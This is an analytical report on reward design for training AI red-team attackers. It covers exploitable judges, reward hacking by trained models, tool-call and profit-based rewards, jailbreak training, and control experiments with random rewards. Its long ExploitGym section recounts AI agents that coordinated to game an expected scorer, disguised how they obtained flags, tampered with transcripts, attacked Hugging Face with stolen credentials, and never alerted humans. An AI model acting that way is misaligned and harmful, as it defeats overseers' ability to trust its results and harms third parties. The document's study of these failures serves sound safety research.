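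Not every faulty judge teaches bad habits. Suppose an attack truly works with probability s, the judge wrongly credits a failure with probability f, and it overlooks a success with probability m. The average reward for that attack is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f = f + s(1 − m − f).

If the error rates f and m do not vary between attacks and add up to less than 1, a more effective attack still earns more reward. The errors make training slower and noisier but do not favour any particular kind of failed attack.

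Problems start when f depends on something the attacker controls. Suppose a judge credits every success and 2 per cent of ordinary failures, but 40 per cent of failures in which the target's reply looks like an official report. An ordinary attack that works 20 per cent of the time earns an average reward of about 0.22. An attack that never works but always draws an official-looking reply earns 0.40, so training will favour it.

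The attacker must also come across such a weakness often enough for training to reinforce exploiting it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies how a judge's weaknesses and a model's habits combine. Its models solve mathematics problems and are not attackers, but they were trained with the same group-relative methods as many attackers.

The model being trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered problems while a language-model judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers chose fourteen such patterns and defined the exposure of each as

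exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers in each training step (256), p is the share of the model's answers that fit the pattern before training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern would earn per step at the start.

The original model wrote these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, and when Lyu and colleagues trained it without making them more common, it exploited none of them within 300 steps. They therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers after replacing some with worthless ones, so that each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They rotated these percentages between runs, so the same pattern was rare in one run and common in another while the judge's vulnerability to it stayed the same. This tests whether the model's habits matter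 without relying on a correlation.

A hidden program checked which answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that fitted the pattern and fooled the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs that used these fine-tuned models. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six, and the pattern the model wrote most often in only two. No pattern in these runs was exploited with an exposure below 1.92 undeserved rewards per step, or about one for every 133 answers. Each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began, which generally happened sooner for those with higher exposure.

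Six further runs pitted a pattern the model wrote more often against one the judge accepted more often. The researchers recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair, and the other had the same winner.

| Judge | Pattern | Written by the model | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
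| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening words only | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The empty explanation, which lost when the model rarely wrote it, won when the model wrote it more often and the judge found its rival less convincing. A list of the judge's weaknesses would not have been enough to predict this without a sample of the model's own answers.

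Exploitation happened only on hard problems. On easy ones, even patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4 did not take hold. The group-relative update offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of roughly 1.9 on hard problems and about 0.7 on easy ones, so a worthless answer that the judge accepted was reinforced much more strongly when few other answers earned a reward. If the judge accepts a pattern less often than it accepts ordinary answers, training will on average discourage that pattern.

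Attacking a well-defended target is like solving a hard mathematics problem in that real successes are rare. A false win may therefore be the only rewarded attempt in its group and get a very large advantage. Nobody has yet repeated the mathematics experiment with attackers, but if its results carry over, attackers are most likely to learn exploits against the strongest targets, where false wins would be especially misleading because they make a strong target look weak.

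Testers cannot tell from a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers how it will treat strange ones. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate on the model's ordinary answers, at 97.9 per cent compared with 93.3. With the same starting models, the fine-tuned judge was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.

Blocking a known exploit also achieved little. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the previously exploited pattern, the model exploited a different one in both, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Some patterns also took over after another had already been exploited, including one with an initial exposure of 0.89, so 1.92 is not a safe limit.

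That figure also depends on the training settings. A flaw that gave the bank's attacker two false wins per round would produce only 100 rewards in fifty rounds, fewer than any exploited pattern had received in the mathematics runs. But the bank's learning rate is a hundred times higher, and it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so the number of rewards needed could be very different. Lyu and colleagues also used one small model and had to make the patterns more common artificially. An attacker might not need this help, because it is trained to write text that manipulates the target, and the same text may also mislead a judge that reads the conversation.

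### Rewards based on forbidden actions

Testers can avoid some of these errors by basing the reward on a recorded event instead of a judge's opinion. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot, which has no tools of its own, to talk to an agent that manages a company's email, bank accounts, travel and messages. Each task names something the agent should refuse to do, such as sending out someone's passport number. The attack succeeds only if the agent makes the required tool calls with the right details or releases the secret itself. An attack does not count as a success if the agent only promises to send the number.

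Slingshot, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, attacked an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter model. It succeeded in 67.0 per cent of attempts on 41 tasks it had not seen in training. Before training, the same model had succeeded in 1.7 per cent, even with instructions on how to deceive the agent.

The reward used in training was not purely a record of events, however. It was

R = (success + quality) × P_quit × P_refusal × P_gibberish,

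where success is 1 or 0 according to the tool calls, and quality is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the attacker carried out its strategy. The penalties multiply the reward by 0.4 if the agent ends the conversation, by 0.5 if it ever refuses, and by 0.2 or less if the attacker writes repetitive nonsense. The same language model decides whether the agent refused.

With this formula, a failed attack can earn a higher reward than a successful one. An attack that succeeds after an initial refusal and gets 0.3 for quality earns (1 + 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.65. An attack that fails but confuses the agent without provoking a refusal, and gets 0.8 for quality, earns 0.8.

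The judge could therefore mislead the attacker during training but could not inflate the 67.0 per cent, because Nellessen and Kachman scored the final test only on tool calls and released secrets. An attacker trained without the quality rating reached 58.5 per cent. It had also trained on single messages instead of conversations, although a separate comparison suggests this made little difference. The judge seems to have helped, but most of the improvement came without it.

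Without the penalty for nonsense, the attacker often used its whole allowance of text to repeat the same demand. It had learned to repeat itself, as in the StruQ case, but here a repetitive attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

A tool call shows that the agent acted, but someone still has to decide whether it should have refused. Nellessen and Kachman tried to settle this in advance by choosing test tasks on which the original agent rarely complied and mostly refused explicitly. This also excluded tasks the agent was unable to do, on which an attacker would learn to give clearer instructions instead of getting past a refusal.

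The selection does not carry over well to other agents. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the agent, an untrained attacker that was not instructed to deceive the agent succeeded in 40.7 per cent of attempts on the same tasks. Slingshot raised this to 56.0 per cent. Many of the apparent successes may therefore be cases where the agent did what it was asked. That could be a serious fault, depending on what the agent's owner allows, but the attacker did not need training to find it.

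The check can also miss real harm. If the attacker is supposed to obtain a passport number but the agent transfers money to a stranger instead, the attack earns no credit for success. This removes credit for off-target attacks, but it also hides a failure the company would want to know about.

### Rewards based on money

An attacker's earnings can measure many kinds of success without a list of forbidden actions. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) rewarded an attacker only for what it earned in four economic games, with no judge. They left the attacker's weights unchanged and used a search program to write variants of its prompt, try each against a fixed target, and keep the most profitable ones.

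In one game, two players divide 100 points, and each has costs of 30. If they agree, their combined profit is 40, and if they don't, both get zero. Any deal that gives the attacker a profit of more than 40 therefore leaves the target worse off than refusing would. The table shows average profits over 20 games in each condition.

| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after it | Target's profit after it |
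|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

The target, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 5 points out of 100, although its costs were 30. The deal was plainly bad for the target, so no judge had to decide whether the attacker's message was deceptive.

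The last row shows why a tester should record the target's result as well as the attacker's. GPT-5.2 lost money on average, which can't be seen from the attacker's profit of 39.10 alone. The two profits add up to only 26, which implies that about a third of the games ended without a deal. In the rest, the attacker must have made about 60 on average, so GPT-5.2 usually either refused or accepted a terrible offer.

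Scoring by profit also doesn't separate attacks from good bargaining. Some of the winning prompts impersonated officials or invented rules, while others used ordinary tactics such as asking for the seller's lowest price. In a trading game where a deal was again worth 40 in total, the attacker's average profit against GPT-5.2 rose from 17.85 to 36.75. If every trade went through, GPT-5.2 still made a small profit. Wang and colleagues accept this deliberately because they define an adversary by the results it causes, not by how its messages look. That definition suits a company that wants its agent to make good deals, but one looking for security faults would have to separate deception from hard bargaining, which again requires someone to judge the messages.

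The researchers also excluded games in which a player gave an answer the rules did not allow. This prevents a formatting error from counting as a successful attack, much as the bank excludes crashes. But it also leaves out any attack that makes the target malfunction.

Many harms involve neither a forbidden tool call nor a profit. An attacker that gets a bank's assistant to insult a customer or give dangerous advice makes no money, and the assistant may not call a tool. Rewarding forbidden tool calls or profit would not train an attacker to find such failures.

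## The ExploitGym runs of July 2026

A scorer can influence an attacker without rewarding it, because a capable agent can read about how a test works and act on that information. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that nobody was running, during a test whose scores would not change their weights.

### Tasks with no solution

In ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into an attack that retrieves a secret flag. Many programs misbehave on certain inputs, but using this to take control of the program takes detailed work on how it uses memory, often against defences designed to prevent such attacks. Wang and colleagues developed the benchmark to measure this skill. Retrieving the flag would not be enough to demonstrate it, because an agent might find an easier flaw or copy a published attack, so the benchmark also requires a judge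 to read the record of each attempt.

Some of the tasks have no solution of this kind. Most of the flaws came from bug reports, many produced by automated tools that feed a program unusual inputs until something goes wrong. For the browser tasks, the developers confirmed that each input triggered its flaw, but this does not prove that an attacker could exploit it. One agent concluded that its assigned flaw affected only data the program then discarded, so exploiting it could never lead to the flag.

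METR, an independent research organisation that investigated the incident, reports the developers' estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit with the assigned flaw. OpenAI found in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any of its models. Both figures could be right because, as METR understands it, OpenAI did not run the judge, so a model that reached the flag through another flaw would presumably have counted as solving the task even if the assigned flaw could not be exploited. Some of the 198 may also be possible but very hard.

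An agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating. If it correctly reports that the task is impossible, it gets the same score as an agent that fails a task it could have solved.

### The message board and the attack

In the second week of July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some for several days. It intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off.

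On 8 July, the agent whose flaw led nowhere left a message where other agents could see it, asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents were exchanging messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

At first the agents mostly helped one another look for valid solutions. By 10 July, according to METR, most of their messages were about general ways to get the scorer to pass them on tasks that could not be solved. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. They broke into the company's systems on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

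The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started. But among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Their decisions were not independent, since nine of the thirty agents that METR's researchers sampled at random had at some point accepted work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The figure of 700 is therefore a poor guide to how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

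### A check that nobody ran

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to get the flag for any task without attacking the target. As OpenAI had configured the test, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting that flag, but the agents treated it as nearly useless.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and their instructions said they would fail if they used anything but the assigned flaw. They concluded that a judge would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got its flag another way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Much of the work on the board went into making flags look honestly earned.

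This behaviour fits a believed reward, meaning the score the agents expected under the rule they thought was in force. It does not fit the actual scoring rule, under which the search was over on the first night. It also does not fit a concern for the instruction itself, since an agent that wanted to follow the instruction for its own sake would gain nothing from merely appearing to have used the assigned flaw.

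An agent that pursues the reward it expects may still be aiming for the actual reward. A student who wants a good mark will study for the exam she expects, even if the examiner has changed it. The agents may have wanted whatever score OpenAI would compute and been wrong about how OpenAI would compute it. Their mistake makes it unlikely that they were simply repeating a habit that had earned reward under the test's actual rule.

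The agents organised days of work around the scoring they had been told about, so this is not reward neglect. Hundreds of them had a passing answer within reach and kept working, which a tester who knew only the real rule might have mistaken for neglect.

The agents also treated their recorded actions as evidence the judge could use against them, but not their chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works), although a judge with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests that training may explain this. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at them. If so, what they expected of the scorer came partly from earlier rewards and not just from the paper.

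Nobody knows how many agents submitted the flag. METR did not examine this closely, and many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs.

The imaginary check seems to have discouraged the simplest form of cheating. It also gave the agents a reason to study the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face.

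### Risking their own tasks for others

Some agents volunteered for experiments that might reveal how the scorer worked but could also crash their own run or ruin their task. In one kind of experiment, the information would reach the board only after the volunteer had submitted its answer and stopped running, so the volunteer could never use it.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, which may explain why they agreed even though doing so seems at first to serve neither the actual nor the believed score. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and several volunteers believed they would be disqualified because they had already seen their flags. One of these still had a very large budget and hesitated before agreeing. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

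The agent that first proposed these experiments made the opposite choice and cancelled its own shortly before submitting. It estimated that the experiment had a more than 10 per cent chance of spoiling its result and a less than 5 per cent chance of helping. This is what one would expect from an agent protecting the score it believed it would get.

That score can explain why agents with poor prospects were more willing to take risks, but not why they chose to help. An agent that is sure to fail and cares only about its own result has no reason to help or to refuse. Several gave reasons unrelated to their own results. One wrote that the experiment would be altruistic because it would help its peers after it was gone. Another promised to take part, then tried to delay. After a recruiter argued that the result could save hundreds of others, it seemed to accept that fairness required it to keep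 its word. METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

The agents may have helped each other because of their training rather than out of altruism. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the unofficial collaboration grew out of this. Helping another agent helps to complete a shared task, but most agents on the board had separate tasks, and the helper often gained nothing. If the agents had simply learned to help other agents, their behaviour would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, much like that of the agent that kept following a bot after the bot had started to lead it astray.

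The agents may also have been following orders. METR notes that they may have taken assignments from the board as instructions, and one volunteer reasoned that it should obey the collective. Distinguishing obedience from a wish to help would require cases in which a coordinator ordered an agent to do something that helped nobody, and METR reports no such test.

### The agent that declined

METR describes one agent that found malicious datasets others had uploaded to Hugging Face, recognised an attack, and decided not to take part. Neither the actual nor the believed score explains this choice, because declining could not improve the agent's result. The agent said it stayed away because the activity was malicious.

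Others held back from particular steps. One agent with access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. Another agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

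So the agents could recognise limits and sometimes kept to them, but the limits only weakly constrained them. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

One refusal can't show how common refusals were. Somewhat fewer than 10 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board did not quickly join the attack, but some of them may just have been busy with their own tasks. Still, the agent that declined had the same kind of task and could see the same board as those that joined, so belief in a score did not determine what every agent would do.

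### Answers or the scorer

Early press coverage gave a simpler motive for the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, reported that the agents meant to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI still says something similar, that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR disagrees about the emphasis. It had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining and list every reason that appeared in their reasoning.

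| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents were interested in the scorer, and nearly as many in solutions or records. When the same model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's record either to copy the attack or to see what the scorer had accepted.

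The agents' situation supports METR's reading. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no valid solution to steal, and they already had a way to get the flag. They lacked a way past the judge they expected. This matters for test design because hiding the answers more securely would stop agents from copying them, but not from finding out what the scorer will accept.

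The evidence for any motive is indirect, since it consists mostly of what the agents wrote while reasoning, and a written reason may not be what caused the action. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. This was far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. METR had no time to check the 100 classifications in detail. Agents had also tampered with parts of some transcripts, which makes those transcripts unreliable.

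METR's main set of transcripts also came from a search for agents that had used the board, so it doesn't show what the other agents did with impossible tasks. Many may have reported failure. METR could not question the internal model or run it again because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. METR therefore could not test, for example, whether the same agents would submit the flag and stop if told that only the flag counted.

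### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and to earlier training that had rewarded cheating.

Its best evidence concerns the impossible tasks, the 198 that no model had ever solved. They made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Part of the gap is probably because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the board.

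The agents also rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI allowed them to reason, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. But more time gives any agent more chances to find the board, so this pattern can't show whether they joined because they were persistent or because they ran for longer.

The messages also had a precedent in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether any other agent had a file that it needed but could not reach. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

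Training had also rewarded cheating directly. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the interface had no way to set one. It took control of more of the system than it was supposed to, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run for the internal model.

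These rewards changed the model's weights, so they could have produced the behaviour seen in July even though the ExploitGym scores did not change the weights. They could have taught the model to look for a way around any obstacle, or to work out what a scorer rewards and supply it. Turner's essay raised the question of whether reward itself becomes an agent's aim, and these examples fit either answer. The rise in probing is also only a correlation. A model that becomes more capable during training will find more ways around obstacles, and OpenAI does not report a comparison with a model trained without the faulty rewards.

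After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products instead of the sparser research set-up. OpenAI's report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the set-up for Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report doesn't include the underlying rates or name the model. OpenAI had stopped running the internal model by 25 July, so the result may come from a different one.

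If the result holds for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it is evidence that their pursuit of a passing score depended on what they were told. The Codex system prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The July instructions restricted how the agents could solve their tasks, but presented the restrictions as a condition for passing, and the agents treated them as one more part of the scorer to get around.

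## Testing whether an attacker responds to its reward

METR could not rerun the agents that attacked Hugging Face under a different scoring rule, but testers who train their own attacker can run that kind of experiment. They first have to account for the possibility that an attacker with a low score is simply unable to do better.

### Comparing results with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's results with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

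GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]),

where E[R] is the agent's average result, E[R₀] is the average result of acting at random, and E[R*] is the best average result open to any policy with the same relevant abilities. A value of 1 means that the agent used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A value above 1 means that the testers underestimated its abilities.

Nobody can observe E[R*] directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading contained random error. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated a builder that made mistakes of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed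 tallest. The simulated towers show what the model would have built if it had measured as carefully as it could.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

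The same calculation works for an attacker. Suppose the bank's attacker has to pass for staff, get the assistant to open a customer's record, and get it to read out the account number. When the bank tests these steps separately, the attacker succeeds at 80, 70 and 50 per cent of attempts. If the steps are independent, full use of its abilities would give 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Stock messages sent at random succeed 2 per cent of the time, and the attacker's complete attacks succeed 15 per cent of the time, so

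GD = (0.15 − 0.02) / (0.28 − 0.02) = 0.5.

Against a stronger assistant, the attacker might manage the steps 40, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, which multiply to 0.06. If 6 per cent of its complete attacks succeed, its goal-directedness is 1. In that case the lower success rate, unlike the higher one, reflects the attacker's full ability.

The estimate fails if the attacker also holds back on the subtasks. If it had scored only 60, 60 and 42 per cent against the first assistant, the product would have been about 0.15 and its goal-directedness would have appeared to be 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than long tasks, but this is doubtful for an attacker with safety training, which may refuse any step that looks like an attack. They also assume that the model understands how the steps fit together, since otherwise poor planning would look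 like a lack of effort.

The result also depends on what R measures. An attacker that hacks its reward could have a goal-directedness near 1 when R is the judge's score and near 0 when R counts confirmed leaks, so the bank should calculate both. Neither figure shows whether training affected the attacker's behaviour, so the bank has to change the reward to find out.

### Four ways to change the reward

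The bank can train several copies of the attacker from the same starting weights and change only the rewards that reach the update.

Giving every attack the same score removes the reward signal, so training should not change the attacker. This test mainly checks that the training code works, because any change must come from something other than the reward.

The bank can randomise the reward by shuffling the real scores among the attacks in each group. This keeps the mean and standard deviation the same, so the advantages are as large as before, but a good attack is no more likely than a bad one to receive a high score. Any consistent improvement must then come from some other part of the training. The bank could also assign rewards by coin flip. This doesn't preserve the distribution of scores, but it lets an attacker that writes single messages train without contacting the target or the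 judge.

Reversing the reward means replacing r with 1 − r. In the bank's update, this exactly reverses the sign of every advantage:

((1 − r) − (1 − μ)) / (σ + 0.1) = −(r − μ) / (σ + 0.1).

An attacker that responds to its reward should become worse than it was before training. This test works best when the untrained attacker already succeeds fairly often, since an attacker that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has little room to get worse.

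Finally, the bank can swap the rewards for two goals, rewarding the attacker for obtaining a loan promise when the prompt asks for an account number, and vice versa. An attacker that responds to its reward should learn to send the loan attack when told to get the number. If the judge rewards any breach regardless of the goal, the swap won't change the scores. The bank can check for this fault before training by rescoring stored attempts with the rewards swapped.

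For a model that developers only instruct and do not train, the equivalent test is to change the description of the scoring in its instructions. The table lists the results to expect from a trained attacker under each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Different reward in training | Repaired scorer and more training | New conditions without more training | Results compared with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
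| Neglect | Much the same attacks | Much the same attacks | Much the same results as the untrained attacker | No fixed prediction, since prompting alone may bring success |
| Hacking | Different attacks | Drops the exploit, but may find another | Keeps earning credit if the scorer has the same flaw | High on the judge's score, low on confirmed leaks |
| Misgeneralisation | Different attacks | No change, since the scorer was already right | Skilfully pursues something other than its goal | High in training conditions, low in new ones |
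| Inability | Different attacks only if it can earn the new reward | No change, since there was no false credit | Succeeds more often against an easier target | High, even if few attacks succeed |

If the bank only shuffles the scores, an attacker that never succeeds will look like one that neglects its reward, because its scores are all zero and shuffling doesn't change them. The bank should also try a reward that the attacker can already earn, such as one for writing in French. If the attacks change, the original goal was too hard for the attacker to achieve. If they don't, the bank should look for a fault in the training, such as too large a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

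### Models that improved under random rewards

These tests are needed because improvement during training does not prove that an attacker responded to its reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, using group-relative training with five different rewards, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

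| An answer earned a reward if | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip carried no information about which answers were right, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. When the researchers set the chance of a reward to zero, the model did not change, as expected from the update rule.

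Shao and colleagues attributed part of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write its reasoning as Python code, which it could not run. Before training, about 65 per cent of its answers used code, and 60.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share using code to about 90 per cent or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a share of 90 per cent would have raised overall accuracy from about 49 to 58 per cent. Even if every answer had used code, the gain would have been under 12 points, so the model must also have improved in some other way.

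In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. If a probability can rise by at most a fifth, a word at 0.02 can reach only 0.024, but a word at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits how much random rewards can raise the probability of rare words but not common ones, which can strengthen the model's existing habits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, critics of the clipping explanation calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a signal and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

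A rival explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained the same Qwen model on new calculation problems it could not have memorised. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, made small and unstable gains at best with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones. The original experiments also showed much smaller gains from spurious rewards on a 2025 competition whose questions were newer than the models. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve with spurious rewards on any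 of the tests.

Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic problems too. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in sixteen runs for each combination. One version came from the end of the model's general training on text, and the other from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen material.

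| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the outcome depended on the model as well as on which answers happened to earn a reward. It also depended heavily on luck. One of the sixteen runs in that row gained 66.5 points to reach 80 per cent accuracy, while the other fifteen gained less than half a point each on average. A tester who ran this control only once would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing.

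The effect of random rewards also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Random rewards raised the accuracy of an even later version of OLMo-2 from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. An attacker's prompt also contains instructions, often including a strategy, so training on random rewards might strengthen the behaviour those instructions already encourage.

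Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest expected performance that a permitted kind of training can produce within a given budget. Before training, two versions of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, the best run of one version solved 8.5 per cent and the best run of the other solved 55 per cent. An attacker's score before training is therefore a poor guide to whether training could make it dangerous. These results probably overstate the difference in reachability, because they come from the best runs and reachability is defined by the average over runs.

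Most of the Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 fits the definition of reward neglect, because a similar gain would have occurred under a quite different reward. But the same model's performance collapsed under inverted rewards on fresh problems, so it could respond to a reward. A test on one task therefore can't show whether an attacker will neglect its reward on another.

### The missing control for attackers

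*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the causes of an attacker's success. Its attacker is a small network that chooses one of five ways to edit a prompt at each step, such as shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper language model makes the edit. A search procedure picks the starting template for each episode (a fixed number of steps) from a collection that begins with known jailbreaks and grows as new ones succeed.

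The researchers compared two rewards. The dense reward rises gradually as the target's reply becomes more similar to a reference answer from a model without safety training. The sparse reward gives credit only if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and the reply contains no refusal phrase. The table gives success rates over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Target | Unmodified harmful prompts | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
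|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

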